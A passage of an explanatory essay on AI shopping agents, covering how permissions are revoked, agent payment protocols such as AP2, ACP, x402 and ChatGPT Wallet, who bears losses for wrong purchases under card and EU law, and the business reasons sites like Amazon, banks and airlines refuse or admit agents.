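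Some limits don't depend on the user's attention. Mercury sends a transfer requested by an agent only after it passes the account's existing approval rules. If a company requires a second person to approve large payments, that rule also applies to the agent's requests, even if someone clicked through the sign-in page carelessly. Ordinary shops could do something similar, such as setting a low default spending limit for agents that customers have to raise deliberately, but they may not want limits that reduce sales.

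### Taking permission back

A user who no longer trusts an agent has to cancel its access everywhere it was granted. At Block, the user can do this by changing one record, because all the services check the same system before they act. Under Poppy, each company keeps its own grant, so a user who has connected Muse to 30 shops has 30 grants to cancel and probably doesn't remember all of them.

The operator can do much of this work. Each shop's sign-in server lists an address for cancelling tokens, so when a user deletes their agent, the operator's software can notify all 30 shops. But if the user's complaint is about the operator, or an attacker has taken over the agent, the user can't rely on the operator's software and has to go to each shop. A shop can also revoke an agent's access itself, which would help if it noticed a problem before its customers did. The OpenID Foundation's Shared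 Signals standard lets services send each other security notices, but only if they have arranged to do so.

Short-lived tokens limit the damage in the meantime. Suppose a shop's session tokens last ten minutes and the shop checks only their signature and expiry time. A revoked agent could continue for up to ten minutes, until it needed a new token and the shop refused. If the shop checks the grant on every request, revocation takes effect at once, but the shop has to do an extra lookup each time. Charles's software also ties most tokens to a secret key that the agent holds and requires a fresh proof with each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

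Revoking Atlas's permission can stop it from ordering another wrong jacket, but it can't undo the first order. Neely points out that this kind of protocol can determine who gets access and still leave open who is responsible for the agent's mistakes.

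## The view that payment and liability are the missing pieces

On this view, shops and banks are reluctant to process agents' orders because card payments were designed for purchases made by people, and it is unclear who bears the loss when an agent's purchase goes wrong. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to deal with this problem. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* warns that the uncertainty could make banks hesitate to approve agents' payments, expose shops to fraud and discourage users from letting agents spend money at all.

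### What a card payment assumes

When a customer pays by card online, the shop's payment processor sends the card number and the amount to a network such as Visa. The network forwards them to the bank that issued the card, which usually approves or declines the payment within seconds. If the bank approves, the shop receives the money a few days later.

This system assumes that a person is present. If the bank has doubts, it can ask that person for a fingerprint or a one-time code through 3-D Secure, a check during checkout. A hosted agent cannot provide a fingerprint, and its user may be asleep if the request arrives at night.

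The shop also treats a click on "Place order" as proof that the customer wanted those goods at that price, but an agent can click it without the customer having approved either.

The shop's fraud system, like its anti-bot system, relies on clues that reveal little about a hosted agent's user. In an early version of AP2, a wallet may also issue a payment credential long before the agent uses it, which gives a thief more time to steal and misuse it.

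Finally, the customer can ask the bank to reverse the charge, which is called a chargeback. The usual grounds are that the customer never authorized the payment, or that the goods didn't arrive or weren't as described. When a customer disputes an online payment as fraudulent, the shop generally bears the loss. If the customer passed a 3-D Secure check, the bank generally does.

A shop can contest a chargeback, but agents weaken some of its evidence. Under a Visa rule from 2023, for example, a shop can point to two earlier orders that the customer didn't dispute and that match the disputed one on certain details, including the device or internet address. An order from a hosted agent may not match those earlier orders, even if the customer asked for it.

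### The $60 jacket under AP2

AP2 replaces the click with signed records called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines two of them. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers paying for it and goes to the user's wallet, the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network. (Older articles describe Cart and Intent Mandates, which were the names in version 0.1.)

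Suppose the agent has found a medium green jacket for $58 including postage, and the user is available to approve it.

1. The shop draws up the order, with the item, the total and the return terms, and signs it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code and not on an AI model.
3. The user checks the order on that screen and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates with the user's key.
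4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the mandate matches the order it signed, and starts the payment.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token covers this order and takes the payment. The processor signs a payment receipt, and the shop signs an order receipt.

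Both mandates contain a hash, a string computed from the contents of the signed order. If somebody changes green to blue or $58 to $85, the hash no longer matches and the checks fail. The Payment Mandate contains the hash but not the order itself, so the card network doesn't need to learn what the user bought.

| Party | What it signs | What it can later prove |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | The order and the order receipt | The user approved this jacket at this price |
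| User | Both mandates | The shop offered this jacket at this price, with these return terms |
| Wallet and card network | Neither mandate nor receipt | The user approved a payment for this order |
| Payment processor | The payment receipt | The payment matched an approved order |

If the user instead wants the agent to wait for a sale and buy the jacket unattended, the user signs "open" mandates in advance, which list acceptable jackets, permitted shops and a budget of $60. These mandates also name the agent's public key, so no other program can use them. When one of the jackets drops to $58, the agent signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key and presents both sets. The shop checks the order against the limits on items and shops, while the wallet checks the limits on payment. A shop that isn't sure the order fits can return an error that brings the user back to approve it.

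An open mandate can't express everything a user might want. AP2's built-in limit on what an agent can buy lists products by their codes, so the agent has to decide which jackets are warm enough before the user signs. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but shops' software would have to support them.

How much a mandate proves depends on whose key signed it. AP2 allows the agent's operator to sign on the user's behalf, and shops accept that signature if they trust the operator. If the user later denies approving the purchase, a record signed with the operator's key is weaker evidence than one signed with a key on the user's phone. Neither record shows that the user read the screen carefully.

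Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, where working groups will continue to develop it.

### Restricted tokens and shared checkouts

A mandate records an approval, but the agent still needs something the shop can charge. OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in 2025 to let users buy things inside a ChatGPT conversation. According to the protocol's website, the shop remains the legal seller, keeps its own payment systems and can accept or decline orders agent by agent. The protocol's first payment credential was Stripe's Shared Payment Token, which stands in for the user's card.

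Each of these tokens works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set date. In the talk *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, Stripe engineer Steve Kaliski issued a token with a $25 limit and successfully charged $25 to it, but Stripe declined the payment when Kaliski tried to charge $50. A $60 token would therefore stop the jacket shop from charging $61, even if the agent had agreed to that price, but it wouldn't stop the agent from buying the wrong jacket for $58.

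The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google and Shopify developed with several large retailers, covers more of the shopping process. An agent can search a shop's catalogue, fill a cart, choose a delivery method and pay by calling functions. In another of Kaliski's demonstrations, an agent bought two books. It sent the buyer's name and the product codes, and the shop replied with the prices, the tax and the payment methods it accepted. The shop sent a new total whenever the delivery choice changed. The agent therefore didn't have to look for the tax and postage on web pages, where many shops leave them out.

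UCP can also carry AP2's mandates. A shop lists the protocols it supports in a file at a standard address, and the mandates apply only if the agent's software supports them too. According to UCP's documentation, the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects the funds.

The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol labels an agent's signed request to show whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. Once the shop verifies the agent, the agent can pay with a token through the shop's normal checkout. Mastercard worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a companion to AP2 that lets shops and banks check a user's approval independently. In June 2026, Visa announced that it was connecting its network to ChatGPT, according to ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026).

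These schemes overlap, and their payment credentials don't work across networks. In August 2026 the AAIF (Agentic AI Foundation), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, noted that Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and American Express had each built a limited credential tied to its own network. Nobody had published an open standard that covered them all. The AAIF also cites July research that found 33 vulnerabilities in three agent commerce platforms. The researchers could exploit weak checks in the payment process whichever AI model the agent used, so a better model would not have fixed those checks.

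### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

The first large test of buying through a chatbot went badly. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout for US users on September 29, 2025, according to Kahn's *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (2025). The service used ACP. Etsy, Shopify and Walmart signed up early, and from November Walmart offered about 200,000 products through it. The share of shoppers who went on to buy was roughly a third of the share among users who clicked through to Walmart's site, as Albu (2026) reports in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*. Walmart ended the pilot and put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. Users now sign in to their Walmart accounts and pay through Walmart's system.

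In March 2026, OpenAI moved purchases to apps that retailers run inside ChatGPT (Mishra, 2026, *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps*). OpenAI said the first version lacked the flexibility it wanted to offer, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's plans to make ChatGPT more like Amazon aren't going so well*.

Trade publications give more specific reasons. The Keyword reports that only about 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants had gone live, and that shoppers preferred familiar sites where they had saved cards and an order history. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* reports that, as of February, OpenAI had not yet set up a way to collect and pay state sales taxes.

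Shops had work to do, taxes were complicated and customers already had somewhere convenient to pay. None of these problems was a failure of the payment token, so the episode counts against the idea that agents lacked only a safe way to pay. The evidence is imperfect because users pressed the final button themselves, so Instant Checkout didn't test an agent buying alone. The people who clicked through to Walmart may also have already been more inclined to buy.

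*Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that Shopify orders that started with AI had risen fifteenfold by September 2026. It also reports that tests by QAwerk, a software testing company, found that shops' checkouts, product data and refunds weren't ready for agents.

OpenAI's second attempt, ChatGPT Wallet, requires less of shops because it lets a Dot pay through their existing checkouts. OpenAI launched it on November 13, 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with Face ID or a similar check. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. The approval also creates a record of what the user authorized, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet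 With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

A valid card number doesn't guarantee that an agent's purchase will go through. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), shops have to avoid blocking agents by accident, and payment and fraud systems have to recognise agents' legitimate purchases. OpenAI asks merchants in its guide to accept Web Bot Auth signatures, and is working with four fraud-detection firms, including Forter and Riskified. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that the fraud systems in front of an ordinary checkout may still refuse the order.

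At launch, only adult US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro with eligible US cards could use ChatGPT Wallet. The user has to approve every purchase, so an agent can't buy a jacket overnight when the price drops. OpenAI expects that users will eventually let agents make purchases within limits on spending, category or time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

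### Payments between machines

Agents may also buy things that a person would never put in a shopping cart, such as one weather report or one search of a database. Cards are too expensive for this. At a typical US online rate of 2.9% plus $0.30, the fee as a share of the price is:

fee ÷ price = 0.029 + 0.30 ÷ price (in dollars)

The fee is $2.04 on a $60 jacket (3.4% of the price), about 33 cents on a $1 purchase, and just over 30 cents on a one-cent purchase, or about thirty times the price.

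Sellers can get around this by taking a larger payment in advance. If an agent pays $20 and the seller deducts one cent per request, a single card fee of 88 cents covers 2,000 requests. But the agent then needs an account with every seller, and opening accounts is one of the steps where agents get stuck.

x402, a protocol created by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, needs no account. It is named after a code that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s. A server that can't find a page returns the code 404, and 402 means "Payment Required", but for decades browsers had no standard way to respond to it. Under x402, the server answers a request with this code, a price and a place to send the money. The agent signs an authorization for that amount and repeats the request. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the authorization to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and the server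 delivers the data after the payment has gone through. The money is usually a stablecoin, a digital currency whose value is tied to the dollar.

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, uses the same code but also accepts cards and other wallets. In Kaliski's demonstration, a program requested weather data for a New York ZIP code from a server. The server replied with a price of one cent and a payment address. The program paid on a test network and repeated the request, and the server returned the data.

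Even one payment per request may be too many for some sellers. Guillaume Poncin, chief technology officer of the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, said in the same session that Alchemy sells thousands of API calls for $1 and that most of these protocols don't support this well. One response is MPP's payment sessions, which cover continuing use.

An agent needs a wallet to pay in stablecoins. In August 2026, Cloudflare announced one that the user fills by bank transfer. *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* (Roberts, 2026) reports that users can set spending limits and a list of approved merchants. A wallet limit applies to total spending across all shops, unlike a limit set at a single shop. Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, expects developers and AI companies that buy data to use such payments first, and ordinary shoppers to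 follow.

So far, agents and other programs have made many of these payments but spent little money. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain over 30 days ending in early August 2026. They totaled $639,049, or about $21,000 a day, and averaged 5.5 cents each. At the card rate above, the fees would have been about $3.5 million, more than five times the value of the payments, which supports the case for a separate system.

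The $639,049 is best treated as an upper limit on genuine sales through the payment routes Jin and colleagues tracked, and the true value may be much lower. They matched each payment's payer, recipient and amount to the blockchain's records, which confirms that money moved but not why. Their count would include payments by developers testing a service, or by owners using their own service to make it look busy. They found five sellers for every buyer, and the average seller received less than $8 in the month, so many of the services were probably experiments.

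The software is also immature. Jin and colleagues found that the problems developers reported included services that delivered work without being paid and others that rejected valid payments.

Such a failure hardly matters for a one-cent weather report, but a user buying a jacket would want a chargeback, and a stablecoin payment normally has no card issuer that can reverse the charge.

### Who pays for the wrong jacket

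Suppose the user wanted a green jacket and the agent ordered a blue one. If the shop listed it as blue and delivered it promptly, the shop did nothing wrong. The simplest remedy is to send the jacket back. EU law gives online shoppers 14 days to withdraw from most purchases without giving a reason, although they may have to pay the return postage. In the US, the right to return mostly depends on the shop's policy. Neither helps much with a non-refundable hotel room, since the EU right excludes accommodation booked for specific dates.

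If the shop refuses a refund, the user may turn to the bank, which will ask whether the user authorized the payment. US law treats debit and credit cards differently. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. It limits the customer's loss from unauthorized payments, to $50 if the customer reports a lost card within two business days. But a payment doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or another means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. This holds even if the person exceeded the customer's instructions, so a customer who lends a friend a debit card for groceries bears the loss if the friend buys a television.

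An AI agent isn't a "person" under the regulation, so either the user made the payment with a tool, or the operator made it with access the user had provided. Either way, the user probably bears the loss for the blue jacket. The same reasoning applies if the agent spends $90 despite a $60 limit that existed only in its instructions. A court could decide otherwise, since the regulation's drafters had friends and relatives in mind.

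The Truth in Lending Act caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. A charge is authorized, however, if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and a user who gives an agent a card to shop with has probably granted at least one of these. The Act also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but this doesn't help if the agent ordered the wrong item and the seller delivered it.

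The card networks' rules lead to a similar result. Their long-standing grounds for a chargeback include fraud, missing goods and goods that don't match the description, none of which covers a bad choice by the buyer's own agent.

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) treats a payment as authorized if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the customer denies consent, the bank must prove that the payment was properly authenticated, and a record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough. The bank generally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer usually bears at most €50 of the loss, but can bear all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

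PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer must provide two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the approval must be tied to a specific amount and recipient. A user who approves €58 for a particular shop has authorized that payment, even if they failed to notice that the jacket was the wrong colour. When an agent buys unattended, it is less clear whether the user has authorized the payment, because the amount and the shop may not have been settled when the user gave permission. PSD2 does allow consent to a series of payments, so a bank could agree to treat a signed mandate as consent. If the shop initiates the charge and the user hadn't agreed to an exact amount, the user may also be able to reclaim a payment that was far higher than they could reasonably have expected.

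AP2's records would help decide some of these disputes. Version 0.1 included a non-binding guide to the evidence. If the user approved an order with the wrong item in it, the signed mandate shows the approval. If the agent bought something outside the user's limits, comparing the order with those limits shows it. The user then has a stronger argument than under Regulation E alone, because the shop received the limits on goods and the protocol required it to check them. But each payment network decides who bears the loss, and the current version of AP2 does not cover the dispute process.

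According to the same guide, the user, the merchant or the bank would bear the loss in the vast majority of cases. An agent would be accountable only if an important decision it made turned out to be wrong, as when a fraudster takes over a user's agent. This allocation is hard to reconcile with a common principle in the economics of law, that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. When a model confuses blue with green, that party is usually the operator.

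### Loss rules or new ways to pay

The argument for settling losses first is that a shop will accept an order only if its expected profit outweighs its expected loss from fraud. Suppose it earns $15 on a jacket and would lose $60 if the order proved fraudulent, including the cost of the jacket and the dispute fee. The shop breaks even when the chance of fraud is 20%, because 0.8 × $15 equals 0.2 × $60, so it should refuse any order that looks riskier. If the card's issuer took over the fraud losses, the shop could accept the same order from the same agent without any new technology. A new token makes a difference only if it reduces the chance of fraud or changes who pays for it.

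The history of credit cards offers some support for this view. In 1970, the US Congress capped cardholders' losses from unauthorized use at $50. When online shopping arrived, people could type their credit card numbers into unfamiliar websites knowing that somebody else would bear most of any fraud loss.

The counterargument is that existing dispute rules can be extended. AP2's designers wanted to stay close to current regulations and processes, and to use mandates as additional evidence in an ordinary chargeback. 3-D Secure shows that card networks can move losses from shops to banks through their own contracts, without new laws. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items.

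This reply is convincing for purchases that the user approves one at a time. The user has seen the item and the total, much as on an ordinary checkout page, so the existing rules mostly work. Payment problems also can't explain failures before checkout, or on errands that don't require a card, such as returning the old jacket.

The reply is weaker when the agent buys on its own. Suppose the user signed an authorization to buy any of three jackets under $60, and the agent chose the one with terrible reviews. The signatures are valid, the shop delivered what it promised and the price was within the limit. More evidence can't resolve the complaint, because everyone agrees about what happened. The dispute is over whether the user or the operator should pay for the agent's poor judgment. An operator could settle that without a new law or protocol by promising to refund such purchases up to a stated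 amount.

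## The view that many sites have good business reasons to refuse agents

A shop might not want an agent's order even if it knows who runs the agent, trusts the agent's spending limits and has the operator's promise to pay for mistakes. If many site owners feel this way, the main obstacle is consent. A better identity scheme or payment token won't help an agent at a site that earns less from an agent's visit than from a person's.

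*The Agentic Economy* (2025), by David Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research, distinguishes unscripted interactions from unrestricted ones. An interaction is unscripted if a customer's agent and a business can handle a request that nobody programmed in advance, and unrestricted if any agent may deal with any business. Better models and protocols make unscripted interactions possible, but unrestricted ones depend on market structure and governance.

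### The refusals of autumn 2026

Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site entirely from the Muse AI assistant (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Meta refused (Kitson, 2026, *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*). On September 20, twelve days after Muse's launch, Amazon blocked the agent and told users that the agent's access was unauthorised.

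*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) describes two of Amazon's complaints. Muse didn't identify itself as an agent when it made purchases, although Amazon's terms require this. It could also open a customer's account pages and purchase history if the customer asked. Amazon said that such applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate."

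Meta could meet the first complaint by adding a line of text to Muse's requests that identifies the agent, but Amazon might still refuse it. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that Amazon had earlier changed its robots.txt file to exclude two OpenAI programs by name, one that fetches live pages to answer users' questions and one that collects pages for search. Such a rule affects only programs that announce their names, so Amazon was turning away software that already did what it now demanded of Muse. EMARKETER links the decision to Amazon's advertising revenue. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

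Amazon has been less strict about other shops' consent than about its own. Its Buy for Me feature, which it began testing in 2025, places orders on other companies' websites for Amazon customers. In January 2026, some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out.

Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that JPMorgan Chase refuses agents that try to log in with a customer's credentials but supports data sharing that the customer has authorized. That sharing goes through open banking providers, companies that pass account data to other apps. Muse uses one of them, Plaid, to read balances, transactions and investments.

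The US broker Charles Schwab blocks several agents every week, according to *划清界限* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that neither the firm nor the customer controls these agents, and that it is unclear who is responsible if something goes wrong. Schwab's alternative is an MCP server that lets outside models look up balances and research but not move money. According to 中财网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), Citi doesn't let outside agents sign in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platform, and Bank of America wants a person involved before money leaves an account.

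Some travel and local services sites also block some agents. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes The Verge at length, reports that Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing program. Booking refuses agents, while its competitor Expedia works with them, according to 虎嗅网's *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026), a Chinese business site's article that draws on Financial Times reporting.

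### Deliberate and accidental blocks

An agent's failure to complete a task on a site doesn't show that the site has refused consent. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) reports that some agents trigger systems built to stop scrapers and fraud. Users also report that their agents can no longer use Cars.com and Amtrak, which had worked before. Either company could have decided to block agents, but a routine update to its anti-bot software could have had the same effect.

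Amazon's block was clearly deliberate, because the company announced it and named Muse. In less obvious cases, a block that continues after an agent has identified itself with a valid signature suggests that the site means to refuse it. An accidental block should disappear once somebody adds the agent to the list of permitted visitors.

A site can also welcome an agent and still block it by accident. Walmart agreed to let Muse shop on its site, but its anti-bot system could still block Muse unless Walmart reconfigures it.

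The difference affects how much of the lag consent can explain. Some merchants that blocked harmless programs in the September test had also published files to guide AI systems, so they are very unlikely to have meant to keep all AI systems out. Refusals like Amazon's are rarer but affect many errands, because Amazon handles well over a third of US online retail sales by common estimates.

### What a site loses

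Cloudflare's list of 14 problems covers several kinds of harm to sites, as Rijo describes. Sites suffer direct losses from problems such as disputed orders and abused passwords, and they lose income when, for example, an agent reads an article and nobody sees the ads. They also lose knowledge of their customers, because their tools for stopping fraud and rewarding loyalty assume that a person arrives directly.

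The remaining reason to refuse agents is that they lack human limits. Sites plan their capacity and prices assuming that people get tired and give up. A hotel can offer free cancellation because few travellers bother to reserve ten rooms while they make up their minds. An agent could do that in a minute, and the hotel might turn away other guests while the rooms are held.

Advertising revenue is the most obvious thing a retailer like Amazon could lose to agents. Amazon's advertising business brought in about $56 billion in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay when a shopper clicks on a sponsored product. These advertisements are worth less when the shopper is an agent. An agent looking for the cheapest suitable jacket may ignore the sponsored ones. If it clicks on them while collecting prices, the seller pays for a visit from software that an attractive photograph won't influence.

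Airlines depend more on add-ons. While a passenger books, the airline can offer an upgrade, a better seat, an extra bag or a membership, and 虎嗅网 argues that an agent takes away these chances to sell. The agent can still buy a bag if its user needs one, but the airline loses sales to people who hadn't planned to buy anything extra. This commercial motive seems a more natural explanation for Delta's refusal than for a bank's, since the agent is trying to pay Delta, not withdraw money.

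A site also loses control over how customers compare it with its competitors. For decades, Southwest Airlines kept its fares off Expedia and most other comparison sites. Travellers had to visit its own site, where it could point out that the price included two checked bags. A list sorted by fare would have hidden that advantage. A company with loyal customers can hold out for a long time, as Southwest did before joining Google Flights in 2024 and Expedia in 2025.

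Customer data is valuable for similar reasons. Amazon and Meta both sell advertising, and a full record of a person's purchases would help either of them choose which ads to show. Deutscher reports that Meta can in theory access the data in a user's Muse, and that the company is testing a version that would make this impossible. That version would address the privacy complaint, but Meta would still have customers' attention while they choose what to buy.

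Banks would also lose money if agents led customers to stop leaving deposits in accounts that pay no interest. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in such deposits, according to Financial Times figures that 虎嗅网 cites. Paying 1.5% interest on all of it would cost the three banks an extra $24 billion a year. That is an upper estimate for this rate, since some customers would leave their money where it is.

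Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could cause a new kind of bank run by moving customers' money to wherever it earns most. 中财网 reports that US current accounts pay about 0.1% a year on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3% to 5%. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charles Scharf, thinks the worry is greatly exaggerated, because customers can already find better rates and easily switch online.

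Scharf is right that people can already switch, but many don't get around to it, and an agent would do it for them. Banks tend to let agents see balances but forbid them to move money. A bank that feared losing deposits would do this, but a bank that cared only about theft probably would too, so the banks' behaviour doesn't prove that they are protecting deposits.

News sites are the clearest example of this problem, because visits may be their only source of revenue. A shop at least receives an order from an agent, but a newspaper that relies on advertising may earn nothing from the agent's visit and still pay to serve the page. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) argues that forecasts of agent shopping concentrate on adoption and overlook what happens to businesses built on the current web.

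### When it pays to admit an agent

Whether a shop should admit agents depends on how many of the orders agents place would otherwise be lost. Suppose a customer wants $60 worth of household goods. If the customer orders directly, the shop earns a $6 margin on the goods, $1.50 from ads and $2 from add-ons, or $9.50 in total. If an agent places the order, the shop earns nothing from ads or add-ons and pays the agent's operator a $1.20 fee, which leaves $4.80.

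The shop gains $4.80 when an agent places an order it would not otherwise have received, but loses $4.70 when the customer would have ordered directly. If 40 of 100 agent orders are new, the shop gains 40 × $4.80 = $192 and loses 60 × $4.70 = $282, so it is $90 worse off. If 60 are new, it is $100 better off.

The break-even point comes from comparing what the shop earns when it admits agents with what it earns when it refuses them. Let p be the share of agents' orders that the shop would lose by refusing, and f the fee per order in dollars. Admitting agents pays if

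6 − f > (1 − p) × 9.50

which is the same as

p > (3.50 + f) ÷ 9.50

With a $1.20 fee, p has to exceed 49%. Each extra dollar of fee raises the break-even point by about 10.5 percentage points.

| Fee per order | Shop's earnings per agent order | Share of orders that must be new |
|---|---|---|
| Operator pays the shop $1 | $7.00 | 26% |
| No fee | $6.00 | 37% |
| Shop pays $1.20 | $4.80 | 49% |
| Shop pays $2.40 | $3.60 | 62% |
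| Shop pays $6 | $0 | 100% |

Even without a fee, more than a third of the agent's orders must be new for the shop to gain from admitting it, because the shop still loses revenue from ads and add-ons. If the operator paid the shop $3.50 per order, the shop would never lose by admitting the agent. Yelp's policy follows this logic, and Neely suggests reading it as a price list rather than a principle. If so, a refusal may be the opening position in a negotiation over the fee, f.

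The same formula helps explain why shops choose differently. If Amazon refuses an agent, many of the agent's users will probably open the Amazon app, where their address and card are already saved, so Amazon's p may be low. A small shop that refuses an agent may lose nearly every order, because the user had never heard of it and the agent will recommend another shop.

Competition can push shops into admitting agents even when they would all earn more by refusing. Suppose two similar shops compete for 100 customers who like to shop through an agent. If both shops refuse agents, the customers shop for themselves and divide evenly, so each shop earns 50 × $9.50 = $475. If only one shop admits agents and all 100 customers go there, it earns 100 × $4.80 = $480 and the other earns nothing. If both admit agents, each earns 50 × $4.80 = $240. Each shop earns more by admitting agents whatever its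 competitor does, but when both admit them, each earns about half of what it would if both refused.

Loyal customers can make refusing the agent more profitable than admitting it. If a competitor had already admitted the agent, but 30 of a shop's 50 customers would still come directly, the shop would earn $285 by refusing the agent and $240 by admitting it. Amazon seems to be making roughly this bet. The bet becomes riskier if people get so used to their agents that they stop opening shops' apps.

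The example leaves out things that could matter more than a dollar of fees, such as disputed orders, returns and whether the customer comes back. It also assumes that agents never buy add-ons, but a user who asks for a printer may well want the agent to add the right ink.

### BargainFinder and Doubao

Online shops were refusing shopping agents thirty years ago. In 1995, Andersen Consulting released BargainFinder, a program that listed the price of a music CD at several online shops. A third of those shops blocked its requests, according to a 1998 survey of shopping agents by Robert Guttman, Alexandros Moukas and Pattie Maes. The shops didn't want to compete on price alone, and the program ignored the reviews and other services on their sites.

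But about as many little-known shops asked Andersen Consulting to include them. They saw the comparison as free publicity, while shops that already had customers saw it as a threat.

Price comparison later became a normal part of online shopping, and its operators eventually charged merchants for it. Google launched its product search as a free service in 2002, began requiring US merchants to pay for listings in 2012, and brought back free listings in 2020. Shops that worry about an agent's fee can point to this history, since a comparison service may be free only until merchants depend on it.

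A more recent dispute in China was over an agent running on the user's own phone. On December 1, 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a ZTE phone. The assistant could read the screen and tap in other companies' apps, for example to compare prices across shops. Within days, users reported that WeChat, the messaging and payment app, had signed them out. Others had trouble with the shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay. ByteDance switched off the assistant's use of WeChat, then restricted its use in financial apps, some games and schemes that reward users for activity.

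WeChat's owner, Tencent, said it had taken no special action and that the assistant might have triggered existing security measures. The episode may have been partly accidental, but it still shows that an agent can have problems even when it uses the user's own device and saved sign-ins.

In January 2026, Alibaba connected its AI assistant, Qwen, to Taobao, which it owns, and Alipay, its affiliate, so that users could order goods and pay within a conversation. Alibaba evidently had no objection to AI shopping as long as it controlled the agent. Security may partly explain this, because a company can inspect its own agent more closely than a competitor's, but using its own agent also let Alibaba keep its direct relationship with customers.

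### Sites that invite agents

Many large retailers admit Muse. Slashdot reports that Meta's partners include Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, and that Shopify has opened its merchants' storefronts to agents. These companies compete with Amazon, so agents that can't shop on Amazon may bring them customers they would otherwise have lost. In the formula, Amazon's refusal raises p for these competitors.

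Retailers that invite agents also set conditions. Walmart planned to introduce Agent Profiles in November, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). A customer can limit an agent's spending to $50, $100 or $200, or approve every order, and the agent never sees the customer's card details. To let an agent buy a $60 jacket without approving the order, a customer would need at least the $100 limit, which is looser than the customer wants but safer than full access to the account.

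Home Depot says it will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customers they act for, and it is discussing with Meta how Muse should do this. For a retailer with this policy, the obstacle is identity, and a technical standard could remove it. Schwab's position is similar for balances and research, but not for transfers. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital lets AI assistants place trades if the user approves each one, but does not let them make payments or withdraw money.

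These cases are evidence against a strong version of the consent argument, which holds that sites have already decided whether to allow agents and that technology is irrelevant. Consent often depends on what a site can check and limit. Walmart could hardly have offered a $50 cap if it had no way to tell an agent's orders from the customer's own.

In one PYMNTS survey, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents. In another, only 15% had product data that agents could read, so even among merchants that want the orders, most still have technical work to do.

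### Do agents bring new sales?

The available sales figures don't show whether AI increases a shop's total sales, which is what matters most to shops. Shopify orders that started with AI rose fifteenfold, but that figure doesn't show how many of those customers would have bought from the same shop anyway. Walmart's first experiment with ChatGPT didn't show whether its total sales rose or fell.

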